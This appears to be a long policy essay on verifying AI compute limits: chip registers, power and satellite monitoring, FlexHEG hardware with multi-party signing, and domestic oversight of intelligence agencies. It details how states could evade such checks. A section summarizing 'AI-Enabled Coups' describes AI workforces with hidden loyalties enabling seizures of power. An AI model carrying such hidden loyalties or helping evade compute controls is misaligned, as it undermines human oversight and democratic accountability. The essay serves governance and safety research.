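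Records of who owns AI chips and where they are remain incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in three days. More likely, they belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has located house only 15 percent of the total.

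Chip accounting can expose a secret programme if the government has to import its chips. It is much less effective when the government buys them at home, because the seller, the regulator and the buyer are all under that government's authority. Foreign inspectors checking on the Pentagon, for example, would need to see Nvidia's domestic sales records, including its sales to contractors.

Inspectors can check a random sample of the entries in a chip register rather than every chip. If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance of finding at least one false entry in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose a defence ministry has declared 100,000 chips but moved 1,000 of them to a secret site, so that f is 0.01. Checking 300 entries gives the inspector a 95 percent chance of finding a chip missing. If the ministry had moved only 100 chips, the same 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of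 finding one missing, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The method works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the host cannot bring back a missing chip in time for the check. It cannot find chips that were never registered.

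### Satellites and electricity meters

Cooling equipment is the easiest part of a large data centre to recognise from above. Epoch AI's researchers estimate a site's power use by counting the cooling units and their fans in satellite images, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need the kind of cooling plant normally used for much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. An automated classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones.

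Satellites are valuable when the suspect is a state because they can photograph its sites without its permission. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists describes satellites as an independent check on what companies and permits disclose. But a photograph of a military building cannot show what the computers inside are doing.

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, the largest group that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered, would draw about 26 kW with cooling, about the same as 20 American households. The chips would draw this power day and night, whereas most businesses use far less when they are closed. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only 0.8 percent had a load as flat as an AI site's.

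A Canadian utility, BC Hydro, has already used power measurements to look for hidden electricity use. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. BC Hydro looked for gaps between the power entering each part of its network and the power recorded by customers' meters. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each drawing about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

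Hiding the chips behind the electricity meter of a much larger customer would make them harder to find. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, assuming the chips work at about 80 percent of their peak. At 40 percent, the run would need twice as many chips. But only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal even the 20,000-chip run, so inspectors could visit them all.

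Smaller groups of chips could be hidden in far more places. In one of Parshall's examples, a covert network uses 130 sites among 235,000 possible hosts. By the sampling formula, inspectors would need about 5,400 random inspections to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, or 2,700 a year over two years. In many of the other cases, the number is closer to the 30,000 inspections that America's workplace safety agency carries out each year.

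Parshall is mainly concerned with private evaders. A government could order a utility to withhold or alter its data, or could generate its own power, a case Parshall leaves for later work. Grid monitoring therefore reveals a state's programmes to outsiders only if the state shares honest data with them. It also gives the state a powerful way to watch its own residents. Sacramento's utility, for example, gave the police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average, about a seventh of what a group of 16 H100s would draw.

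### What declared chips are doing

A government could also break a limit on chips it had declared, by running one job and reporting another. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which might be enough by itself if it worked fully:

- security features inside AI chips;
- network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
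- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

The network taps would record a random sample of the traffic, and a trusted computer would compare it with what the declared job should produce. That computer could also rerun pieces of the job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes putting a related device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to compute a fingerprint of all data going in or out. An auditor could later pick any fingerprint and require the host to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. A government might still train a banned model inside the data centre, but it would struggle to send the model out by cable without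 leaving evidence.

Power sensors would show, within a margin of error, whether the chips had used more electricity than the declared work required. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent error would leave the electricity use of 5,000 chips unexplained, which is as many chips as Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide in one place anyway.

A software classifier can recognise training without access to the model or its data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Tajdari, 2026) tested this on nine kinds of GPU, using readings that Nvidia's chips already produce. Over five rounds, Tajdari tried 20 families of evasion and improved the classifier in response. Its final score was 98.2 percent. The method could help a cloud company spot a customer's undeclared training. It would be less reliable against a government that owned the machines, because the readings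 pass through software that the owner controls. Baker and colleagues favour separate sensors that both sides have examined, but these would be slow to install, and much of the technology does not exist yet.

Several imperfect checks may still work well together. In ordinary computer security, one mistake by the defender can be enough to lose a secret. MIRI researchers argue in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* that this is reversed for a cheat who has to stay hidden, who fails if any layer of checks catches them once. The argument is good when being caught has serious consequences, but a government that expected no penalty could take more chances.

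### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Training a leading model takes many people, and any of them could reveal a secret programme. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in the paper for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out others who would know something, such as the people who built the data centres.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so a treaty could use them from the start. Interviewers could question staff separately and look for contradictions. Whistleblowers would need regular private meetings with inspectors, because their government could otherwise stop them from making contact.

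Governments can keep staff quiet in ways that companies cannot, by choosing people with security clearances, watching them and imprisoning those who leak. Secrets still get out, but often too late. The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme began in 2007 and Edward Snowden's leaks exposed it only in 2013, whereas a training run can be over in three months. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could leak.

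Foreign intelligence agencies can look for a secret programme without the suspected government's consent, by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. However, an agency that discovers a secret programme may keep quiet to protect its source, and agencies have little reason to look for programmes run by their own government or a close ally.

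*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin initiative, also surveys the options. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight sets of proposals, report that it covers factory inspections, satellites, power monitoring, interviews and whistleblowers, but not signals or cyber intelligence. Governments might more readily accept an agreement without official hacking, but it would lack one of the few methods that work against an unwilling state. More broadly, Koopmanschap and Barten criticise the eight proposals for focusing more on controlling known data centres than on finding hidden ones.

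### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tried to hide them, but that sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 might stay undetected if a government did try. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. Scher and colleagues also say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that it is a significant challenge to rule out a secret project using undeclared chips.

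The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In its plan for a treaty between the United States and China, it estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly by finding large data centres and following customer records. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of AI computing in large data centres that governments could declare at about 99 percent.

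These high percentages assume that both governments open their records, and they come from people who want the treaty. They also leave a lot of computing unaccounted for. If 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, those 300,000 or so chips could together perform 10^26 operations in about ten days, assuming they were as fast as H100s. A secret project of that size might be far behind the open ones and still break a legal limit many times a year. The AI Futures Project's estimate is much more reassuring about a race to superintelligence than about an intelligence agency that wants a capable model for surveillance or hacking, which it could train without catching up with the leading companies.

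### Old stocks, domestic factories and classified sites

Inspectors could record new chips as they left the factory, but for older ones they would have to start with each government's own declaration. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question as unanswered. Smuggling is one reason the total is uncertain. Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to estimate that China had received smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's AI computing. The difference between the low and high estimates is enough chips for about forty simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations each. If China left that many chips out of its declaration, other countries would have trouble proving it.

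Chips normally lose their value quickly as better ones appear. A treaty that slowed technical progress would also keep a hidden stock useful for longer.

Domestic production is a smaller problem for now, because a factory for advanced chips is too large and complex to hide. But a known factory could still send some of its output to a secret programme. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in one year, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. If the official count were 2 percent too low, it would miss 15,000 chips. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to count the chips at the factory, and the United States would have to accept the same inspections at factories on its own soil.

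Breaches are harder to detect at classified data centres, because finding the building does not show that a breach has occurred. The NSA's data centre in Utah is publicly known, and the journalist James Bamford reported in 2012 that it would need 65 MW. If all of that power went to H100s, they could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has done this there, but satellite images could not show whether it had.

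Baker and colleagues suggest checking such a site without exposing its secrets by using a small computer cluster the inspectors supply and guard, inside an outer area the host controls. The host would feed in its secret records, and only a short answer, such as "compliant", would come out. If the checks needed human judgement, auditors could volunteer to be physically isolated, an idea Baker and colleagues take from the Oxford report.

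*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that a treaty without a military exemption would especially need checks that can withstand deliberate cheating, and that totals, such as the number of operations in a run, would probably not be enough. More detailed checks would require the host to reveal more to the inspectors' equipment. Network taps, for instance, can read traffic between chips only if it is unencrypted or the host shares the key, and an intelligence agency would be very reluctant to agree to either.

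## Chip designs that no single government could exempt itself from

An intelligence agency can refuse to let inspectors into its data centre, so some engineers and policy researchers want to build the limits into the chips, in a form that no single government can remove.

### Why one signing key is not enough

Suppose firmware on every new AI chip blocked training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and Nvidia held the signing key for that firmware. The limit would bind Nvidia's customers, but not the US government if a court order or an emergency law could make Nvidia sign a second version without the limit. Chips at the Pentagon would accept either version, and nobody else would need to know. The Chinese government would have the same power over Huawei.

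Splitting the key between several holders helps only if they are independent. The Clipper chip's two escrow agents were both part of the executive branch, so they answered to the same president.

### How many signatures to require

Under shared approval, a chip stores the public keys of n separate bodies and runs only if it receives valid signatures from at least t of them. A government that wants to exempt its own chips has to obtain t signatures. Stopping every chip takes n − t + 1 refusals, which leaves fewer than t bodies willing to sign. For a fixed n, raising t therefore makes an exemption harder but a shutdown easier.

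The table below assumes that each body has a 10 percent chance of giving in to a government that wants an exemption and, separately, a 10 percent chance of refusing to sign for everyone else.

| Scheme | Signatures needed for an exemption | Refusals needed to stop all chips | Chance of an exemption | Chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27% |
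| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |

An exemption takes three signatures whether there are three signing bodies (3-of-3) or five (3-of-5). A 3-of-5 scheme is easier for a government to capture because it can choose among ten groups of three, but the scheme still works if two bodies refuse to sign.

Real bodies would not have the independence these figures depend on. If the United States held one of five keys and two other holders relied on it for money or military protection, it might already have the three signatures it needs.

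### One approval for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military by default. In a blog post, *d/acc* (2025), he proposed putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware that would let the hardware keep running only with "3/3 signatures once a week from major international bodies". He does not name the bodies. At least one would have no military affiliation, but his wording would allow the other two to have military ties.

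Buterin's proposed signatures would work on any device, whereas an ordinary licence is tied to a specific chip. The three bodies would in effect sign a statement such as "AI chips may run until 14 December". To keep the NSA's chips running during a worldwide pause, they would have to sign a statement that could restart everyone else's chips too. Buterin contrasts this with a shutdown by legal order, which officials could more easily weaken by exempting militaries.

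The three bodies could still sign in secret and give the signatures to only one government. Buterin mentions an optional remedy in which chips would require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone could then copy the signatures and use them. If the aim is to prevent exemptions, this proof should be compulsory, because otherwise preventing them depends on at least one of the three bodies refusing to take part.

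Weekly signing also gives a 3-of-3 scheme many chances to fail. If each body had a 1 percent chance of missing any given week, because of a strike, a lost key or a political quarrel, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be 79 percent. Under a 3-of-5 scheme, it would be about one in 2,000.

Buterin designed the scheme so that, in an emergency, it could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. As long as the signatures kept coming, an agency could train any model and use it for anything, including mass surveillance. Even a 99 percent cut would leave enough of today's chips running to perform 10^26 operations in roughly two weeks. Buterin admits that the idea has flaws and calls it a stopgap, since he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years.

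### Rules that several states have to sign

A FlexHEG is a sealed device in which a second processor checks an AI chip's work. It could enforce a narrower rule, such as a cap on training runs, while other work continued. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how states might share control of the rules. A few major states or blocs would act as "approvers". The factory would store their public keys in every device, and the device would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them.

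No approver could then loosen a limit on its own training runs. But any approver could also veto a new limit, so the rules would be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver allowed. Adding approvers would make abuse harder, but it would also slow agreement and probably make the rules laxer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one key.

Because a device would lock when its rules expired, any approver could stop the world's AI chips by refusing to sign new rules. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the old rules if the full group could not agree on new ones.

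The power to extend old rules creates a way to cheat. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the EU, and any one of them can grant an extension. All three sign a stricter cap on training. One of them secretly extends the old rules and loads the extension into chips at a military site. Those chips cannot detect that a stricter cap exists. Requiring two signatures would make this harder, but any two approvers could then refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

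Aarne and Petrie offer two other remedies. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, though a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a FlexHEG that numbered everything it signed and refused to approve conflicting versions. They leave the details of this to later research.

A public log of every update would also expose a secret extension. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new website certificates without evidence that they were entered in public logs, and a chip could reject unlogged rules in the same way. Each log entry would include a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody could quietly delete or change an old entry. A government might show its own chips a fake log, so the chips would also need signatures from several independent witnesses to the real one. A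 log cannot stop the approvers from granting an exemption, but it would make the exemption public.

Majority voting, unlike unanimity, could impose a limit on an unwilling state. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto anyway, partly because other states could vote to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country. They are probably right, since the permanent members of the UN Security Council insisted on one.

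A chip can enforce only rules about things it can detect, no matter who signs them. Aarne and Petrie point out that the same computation finds a software flaw whether the user wants to repair it or attack through it. Similarly, using a model to search intercepted messages involves much the same arithmetic as using one to search a library. The approvers could therefore cap the size of an intelligence agency's training runs, but they could not write a rule against unlawful surveillance that the chips would reliably enforce.

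### Evidence without enforcement

States could instead use FlexHEGs only for verification. The device would let its owner run anything, but it would produce signed evidence of what the owner had done. Aarne and Petrie suggest using it this way in military data centres with no outside connection, which would release only short statements of compliance. A government could stop providing these statements at any time, but others would notice and could respond.

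Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than enforced rules. If the United States stopped providing evidence, China could drop its own limits the same day. Enforced rules would do the most to prevent a state from openly exempting itself, but they would also give the largest reward to a state that secretly learned to defeat the device. That state could free its own chips while its rivals' chips stayed locked, and it could veto any update that would unlock them.

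Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model of two rival blocs to argue that such agreements could last. In their example, breaking the agreement first gives a bloc at most a 75 percent chance of winning the AI race, the bloc values winning at about 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If losing is worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, before counting the harm from a catastrophe, compared with 1 for keeping it. Only that harm makes staying the better choice, so a government that was slightly more confident of winning, or slightly less worried about catastrophe, might leave.

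### Hardware that rivals can check

Shared signatures offer no protection if the state that made the processor that checks them built a backdoor into it. Aarne and Petrie would start with open-source designs, such as the OpenTitan security chip, and have experts from rival states question every design choice. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a firmware or processor logic design meets its specification. This works much less well for a physical enclosure, so Aarne and Petrie would have rivals design it together.

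Two states that could not work together might each build a processor for the same device. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that the security hardware might then add 10 percent to the cost of a chip instead of 5 percent. But because both processors must agree, either maker could disable the other's chips by causing a mismatch. The 2024 report on FlexHEGs by Petrie and colleagues proposed using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. One faulty or compromised processor could not stop the chip, but two makers could collude to outvote the third.

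Each bloc could also build the enclosures that guard the other's chips. An American company would have a strong incentive to make an enclosure that Chinese engineers could not open, and vice versa. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc supply the other's processors, because an American processor on a Chinese chip might contain a flaw that let the United States restrict the chip.

Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose sending finished parts to randomly chosen test laboratories and examining about one device in 1,000 closely. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 5,000 devices it would be over 99 percent, but with ten only 1 percent. The sampling would work well against a secret training cluster, but it would do little to stop a state from smuggling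 a finished model out of the system, because one compromised device may be enough for that.

Some of these problems disappear if the verification equipment is outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for recording a data centre's traffic, designed so that neither side has to trust the other's computers. Passive splitters, which are pieces of optical fibre with no processor to corrupt, copy the light in each cable. A "Secure Gateway Device" removes signals that someone could hide in the timing of messages or the labels attached to them.

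When the gateway needs a random number, the two sides generate it together. In the usual protocol for this, each side picks a number and commits to it by sending the other a fingerprint of it. They then reveal both numbers and combine them, so neither side can steer the result.

Baker and colleagues warn that even simple taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest that all parties examine simple, open-source devices together and then use the same ones.

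### What a determined state could still do

The designs have different weaknesses against a state that makes chips, owns old ones, pressures the signatories or has the hardware in its own buildings.

| Design | State controls a chip factory | State holds older chips | State can coerce signatories | State has physical possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly 3-of-3 signatures | Can make chips that need no signature | Old chips keep running | Needs all three for an exemption, one for a shutdown | Can try to bypass the trusted chip |
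| FlexHEG with enforced rules | Can make chips without the device | Old chips escape unless owners fit the device | Needs every approver to change the rules | Must defeat the enclosure before it disables the chip |
| FlexHEG for verification only | Can make chips without the device | Can run undeclared work on old chips | Gains little, since it can already stop verifying | Must hide its tampering from inspectors |
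| Processors from two rival blocs | Can make chips without either processor | Old chips escape | Needs help from the other bloc | Must defeat both blocs' protections |
| Gateway on data-centre cables | Gains little, since the gateway does not trust the chips | Covers old chips in the same building | Has no signatories to coerce | Can carry a model out on a disk |

A government could exempt itself most completely by controlling a chip factory, though this would be slow. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state able to make its own AI chips could gradually exempt itself by producing some without FlexHEGs, but argue that other states would have time to react. They also note that no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips in 2025. States could try to prevent any country from developing one by spreading production across rival blocs.

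Older chips would be a problem from the start because millions are already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of these chips and fitting FlexHEGs to some of them, but they concede that nobody could prove that a government had no secret data centre. The gateway has an advantage with older chips because it works with chips of any age. However, it monitors only the cables of a known building, and an agency that trained and used a model inside that building would not need to send it anywhere.

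Physical possession is the hardest threat to judge. An attacker can sometimes make a false firmware signature pass by disturbing a chip's voltage at the right moment. The best enclosures use a mesh of fine conductors to detect drilling. IBM sells small security processors with this protection, but an AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat. A government could also work on a few devices for months in its own laboratory. Aarne and Petrie therefore want random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras and a log inside each device that records when it was switched off.

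The problem is worse in weapons. Aarne and Petrie consider it an open question how to stop an army from replacing a drone's restricted chip with an unrestricted one when a war starts.

### What exists and what it would cost

The technology grew out of export control. A 2024 working paper from RAND, an American research institute, proposed limiting a chip's fast connections to a "Fixed Set" of other chips. This was intended to allow exports that would otherwise fall under the controls, so it was meant to restrain foreign buyers. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues adapted the idea into a basic rule for small clusters.

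FlexHEGs are much less ready than their detailed rulebook might suggest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler offline licences and fixed sets at the same time. The gateway also needs a working demonstration. Cankaya and colleagues expect a test device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a fairly small amount for parts. Equipping every cable of a large data centre would cost more.

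In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment. By their own estimates, hardware built into new chips would miss that target. They estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in leading AI development. If a manufacturer started now, the transition would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

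Adding a processor and enclosure to existing chips would be quicker, taking one to three years, according to Scher and Thiergart. They also warn that there is little precedent for a fast processor that rival states trust.

A firmware update would be even quicker, but rules that needed three governments' approval would then run in firmware that Nvidia could replace on its own.

Nobody has yet measured what a finished device would cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent in normal conditions, 5 percent to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent with strong political support.

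### The power of the signatories

A system that could stop most of the world's AI chips would itself be a great concentration of power. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, acknowledge "significant potential for abuse". They reply that several rival states would have to approve every rule, which would make it hard for any one of them to use the system for its own political aims. They also argue that devices used only for verification would give governments no new power to coerce anyone, and that governments that came to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons would impose some form of control anyway. Aarne and Petrie add that owners could refuse an illegal demand for evidence, though a powerful state could refuse much more easily than a company.

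Such a system could also fail by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A bad FlexHEG update could lock far more valuable machines, and the approvers might have to agree on a repair while their own systems were down. Petrie and colleagues would keep the mechanism that destroys a chip separate from the updatable processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. Their 2024 report still listed faulty updates and stolen or deleted keys among the problems to solve. Buterin would leave out consumer devices, and he expects the nuisance of fetching a signature every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

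Rivalry between the signatories offers no protection when they want the same thing. The United States, China and the EU might all want to exempt their intelligence agencies, and if they were the only signatories, they could approve that exemption together. A public log would reveal the exemption, but only a signatory outside their control could block it. Buterin's non-military body might do so if it were independent. Aarne and Petrie mention that large multinational companies might get votes, but these companies also sell to governments.

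## Binding agencies through domestic law, oversight and suppliers

Even without an international agreement, a country can try to restrain its own agencies. One reason to do so is the risk of a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a small group or even one person could seize power without their help.

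Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, or that someone could hide such a loyalty in systems that others rely on. They also worry that a few officials or executives could have sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning or hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are among the people most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen in an established democracy.

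The argument concerns very capable systems, but a weaker version applies to ordinary surveillance. An agency that uses a model instead of thousands of analysts to read intercepted messages employs far fewer people who might object.

Davidson and colleagues want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Closer oversight of companies gives the executive more knowledge and power, which does not help if the executive is the threat. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to plant a hidden loyalty in an army's systems, but it also makes it easier for the army to replace a company that refuses its requests.

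### Waiving immunity, and the Groom Lake exemption

Principles need someone to enforce them, and Congress can give states that role by waiving federal agencies' immunity from state laws and fines, as it did for hazardous waste. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly allowed it. Six months later Congress passed the *Federal Facility Compliance Act* (1992), which clearly allowed such fines.

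The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read the waiver broadly. Federal agencies could now face fines for even a single violation. Prosecutors could charge an agency's employees, but not the agency itself.

The waste law also let the president exempt a federal facility for a year at a time if this was in the "paramount interest of the United States". The president had to report each exemption to Congress and give reasons. The exemption clause became important at Groom Lake, the secret Nevada air base known as Area 51. Former workers filed two suits in 1994, one against the Air Force and one against the EPA, which had not inspected the base. They alleged that the base had burned toxic waste in open pits and that the smoke had made people ill.

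The EPA then inspected the base, but the waste law would have made the results public. In September 1995 President Clinton signed an order, printed in the Federal Register (1995), exempting the base from any waste rule that would require "the disclosure of classified information" about it to unauthorised people. An appeals court ended both suits in 1998. According to the summary in ELR's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the court relied on the exemption and on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court. It held that the exemption clause had not replaced the privilege, so the government could use both.

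The exemption lasted a year, but presidents kept renewing it. In a 2002 letter to Congress, President George W. Bush said that disclosing information about the base would harm national security (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2002).

The Air Force still had to follow the other waste rules at Groom Lake, but the public had no way of finding out whether it did. A compute law with the same clause would probably have the same result. A cap on training runs would still cover the NSA, but the president would exempt the agency from any reporting that could reach the public, and the state secrets privilege would defeat most lawsuits.

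Suing would be even harder than it was at Groom Lake, because a training run, unlike toxic smoke, usually doesn't injure particular people. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs, including Amnesty International, could not show that the agency had intercepted or was about to intercept their communications.

Better drafting could prevent some of this. Clinton's order blocked disclosure to unauthorised people, which does not include an inspector with a security clearance. A compute law could let the president withhold reports from the public but never from a cleared regulator, and it could let that regulator stop a training run. The president would still have some influence over the regulator if it belonged to the executive branch.

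### What the overseers can see

Several bodies already oversee intelligence agencies in secret.

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's two intelligence committees | Secret budgets, and briefings on intelligence activities | Spending, if Congress passes their proposals |
| Inspectors general | Records and staff of the agency they watch | Nothing directly; they report to the agency's head and Congress |
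| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Applications and compliance reports from the government | Surveillance that needs its approval |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counter-terrorism programmes | Nothing; it gives advice |
| Britain's judicial commissioners | Warrant applications, and agencies' records through a team of inspectors | Warrants, before they take effect |

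None of these overseers approves how much computing an agency buys or what size of model it trains. The congressional committees come closest, because they could notice a purchase of 10,000 AI chips in a secret budget. They have more trouble checking what an agency does with its equipment. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed files on computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's treatment of prisoners. The CIA had supplied the computers and kept them in its own building. Congressional staff who wanted to read the logs of an NSA data centre would also have to work on the NSA's machines.

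Inspectors general have better access but less protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those for the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, and the Energy Department, which owns the El Capitan supercomputer. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

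The surveillance court can refuse permission, which is a stronger power than either of these, but it relies heavily on the government's account of the facts. In 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking Americans' phone records against a list of about 17,800 numbers. Only about 1,900 of them met the court's standard. The practice had gone on for more than two years. A judge could ask which AI model would sort the intercepted messages, but has no power over the model's size or the computers used to train it.

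The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that the same phone records programme lacked an adequate legal basis. The board would be a natural body to study how agencies use AI. But it has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, and in January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one member. Without a quorum, it cannot start a new investigation or publish a report as a board.

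In Britain, a minister signs a surveillance warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases, the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner has three working days to decide whether to approve it.

The judicial commissioners also have some influence over what data British agencies use to train AI, though not over how much computing they use. Agencies need authorisation to keep large datasets that are mostly about people of no intelligence interest. A 2024 law made it easier to keep data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to train AI on it. A commissioner must still approve either the individual dataset or its category.

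The British judges have also depended on what an agency told them. For years MI5, the domestic security service, kept intercepted data on systems that did not meet the legal rules for storing and deleting it. It did not tell the commissioners, who went on approving its warrants. The problem came to light in 2019, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully.

### How a classified register could work

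A classified register of large training runs would give overseers specific records to check. Congress could require an agency to file an entry before starting any run above a set size, such as 10^25 operations. The entry would give the location, the number and type of chips, the expected amount of computation, the kinds of data and the purpose. When the run ended, the agency would add the actual amount of computation and the results of its safety tests.

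The office that keeps the register should not answer to the president. One candidate is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress and already has staff with security clearances. It would need a clear right to enter intelligence sites, because agencies have often resisted its audits.

American law already has a similar procedure for covert operations. The president must approve each one in a written "finding" and report it to the intelligence committees. The procedure failed in January 1986, when President Reagan signed a finding that authorised arms sales to Iran and told the CIA's director not to inform Congress. The committees learned about the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. An agency could leave a training run out of the register in the same way.

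Auditors could look for missing entries by comparing the register with invoices for chips and electricity. Suppose an agency owns 10,000 H100s and reports training runs totaling 2 × 10^25 operations in a year. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the reported runs account for only 16 percent of their capacity. The agency might have used the rest for smaller runs or for running finished models, or it might have left the chips idle. The auditors could ask to see the job logs, since the gap alone would not prove a breach.

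The biggest weakness of a register of agencies' own training runs is that an agency can get a powerful model without training one. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a model trained by the AI company Anthropic, since 2024, and such a register would not have included it. A useful register would also have to cover models that agencies buy and the computing they use to run them.

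Agencies would object that the register would attract foreign spies. This concern is fair for a networked database of everything the agencies do with AI, but weaker for a few dozen entries a year kept on a computer with no outside connection.

### Money and staff

Congress can restrain an agency through its budget without waiving any immunity. A one-sentence funding condition could forbid the use of federal money for chips or cloud computing in any large training run missing from the register. Officials who knowingly spend money in violation of such a condition can face criminal penalties, though prosecutions are practically unheard of.

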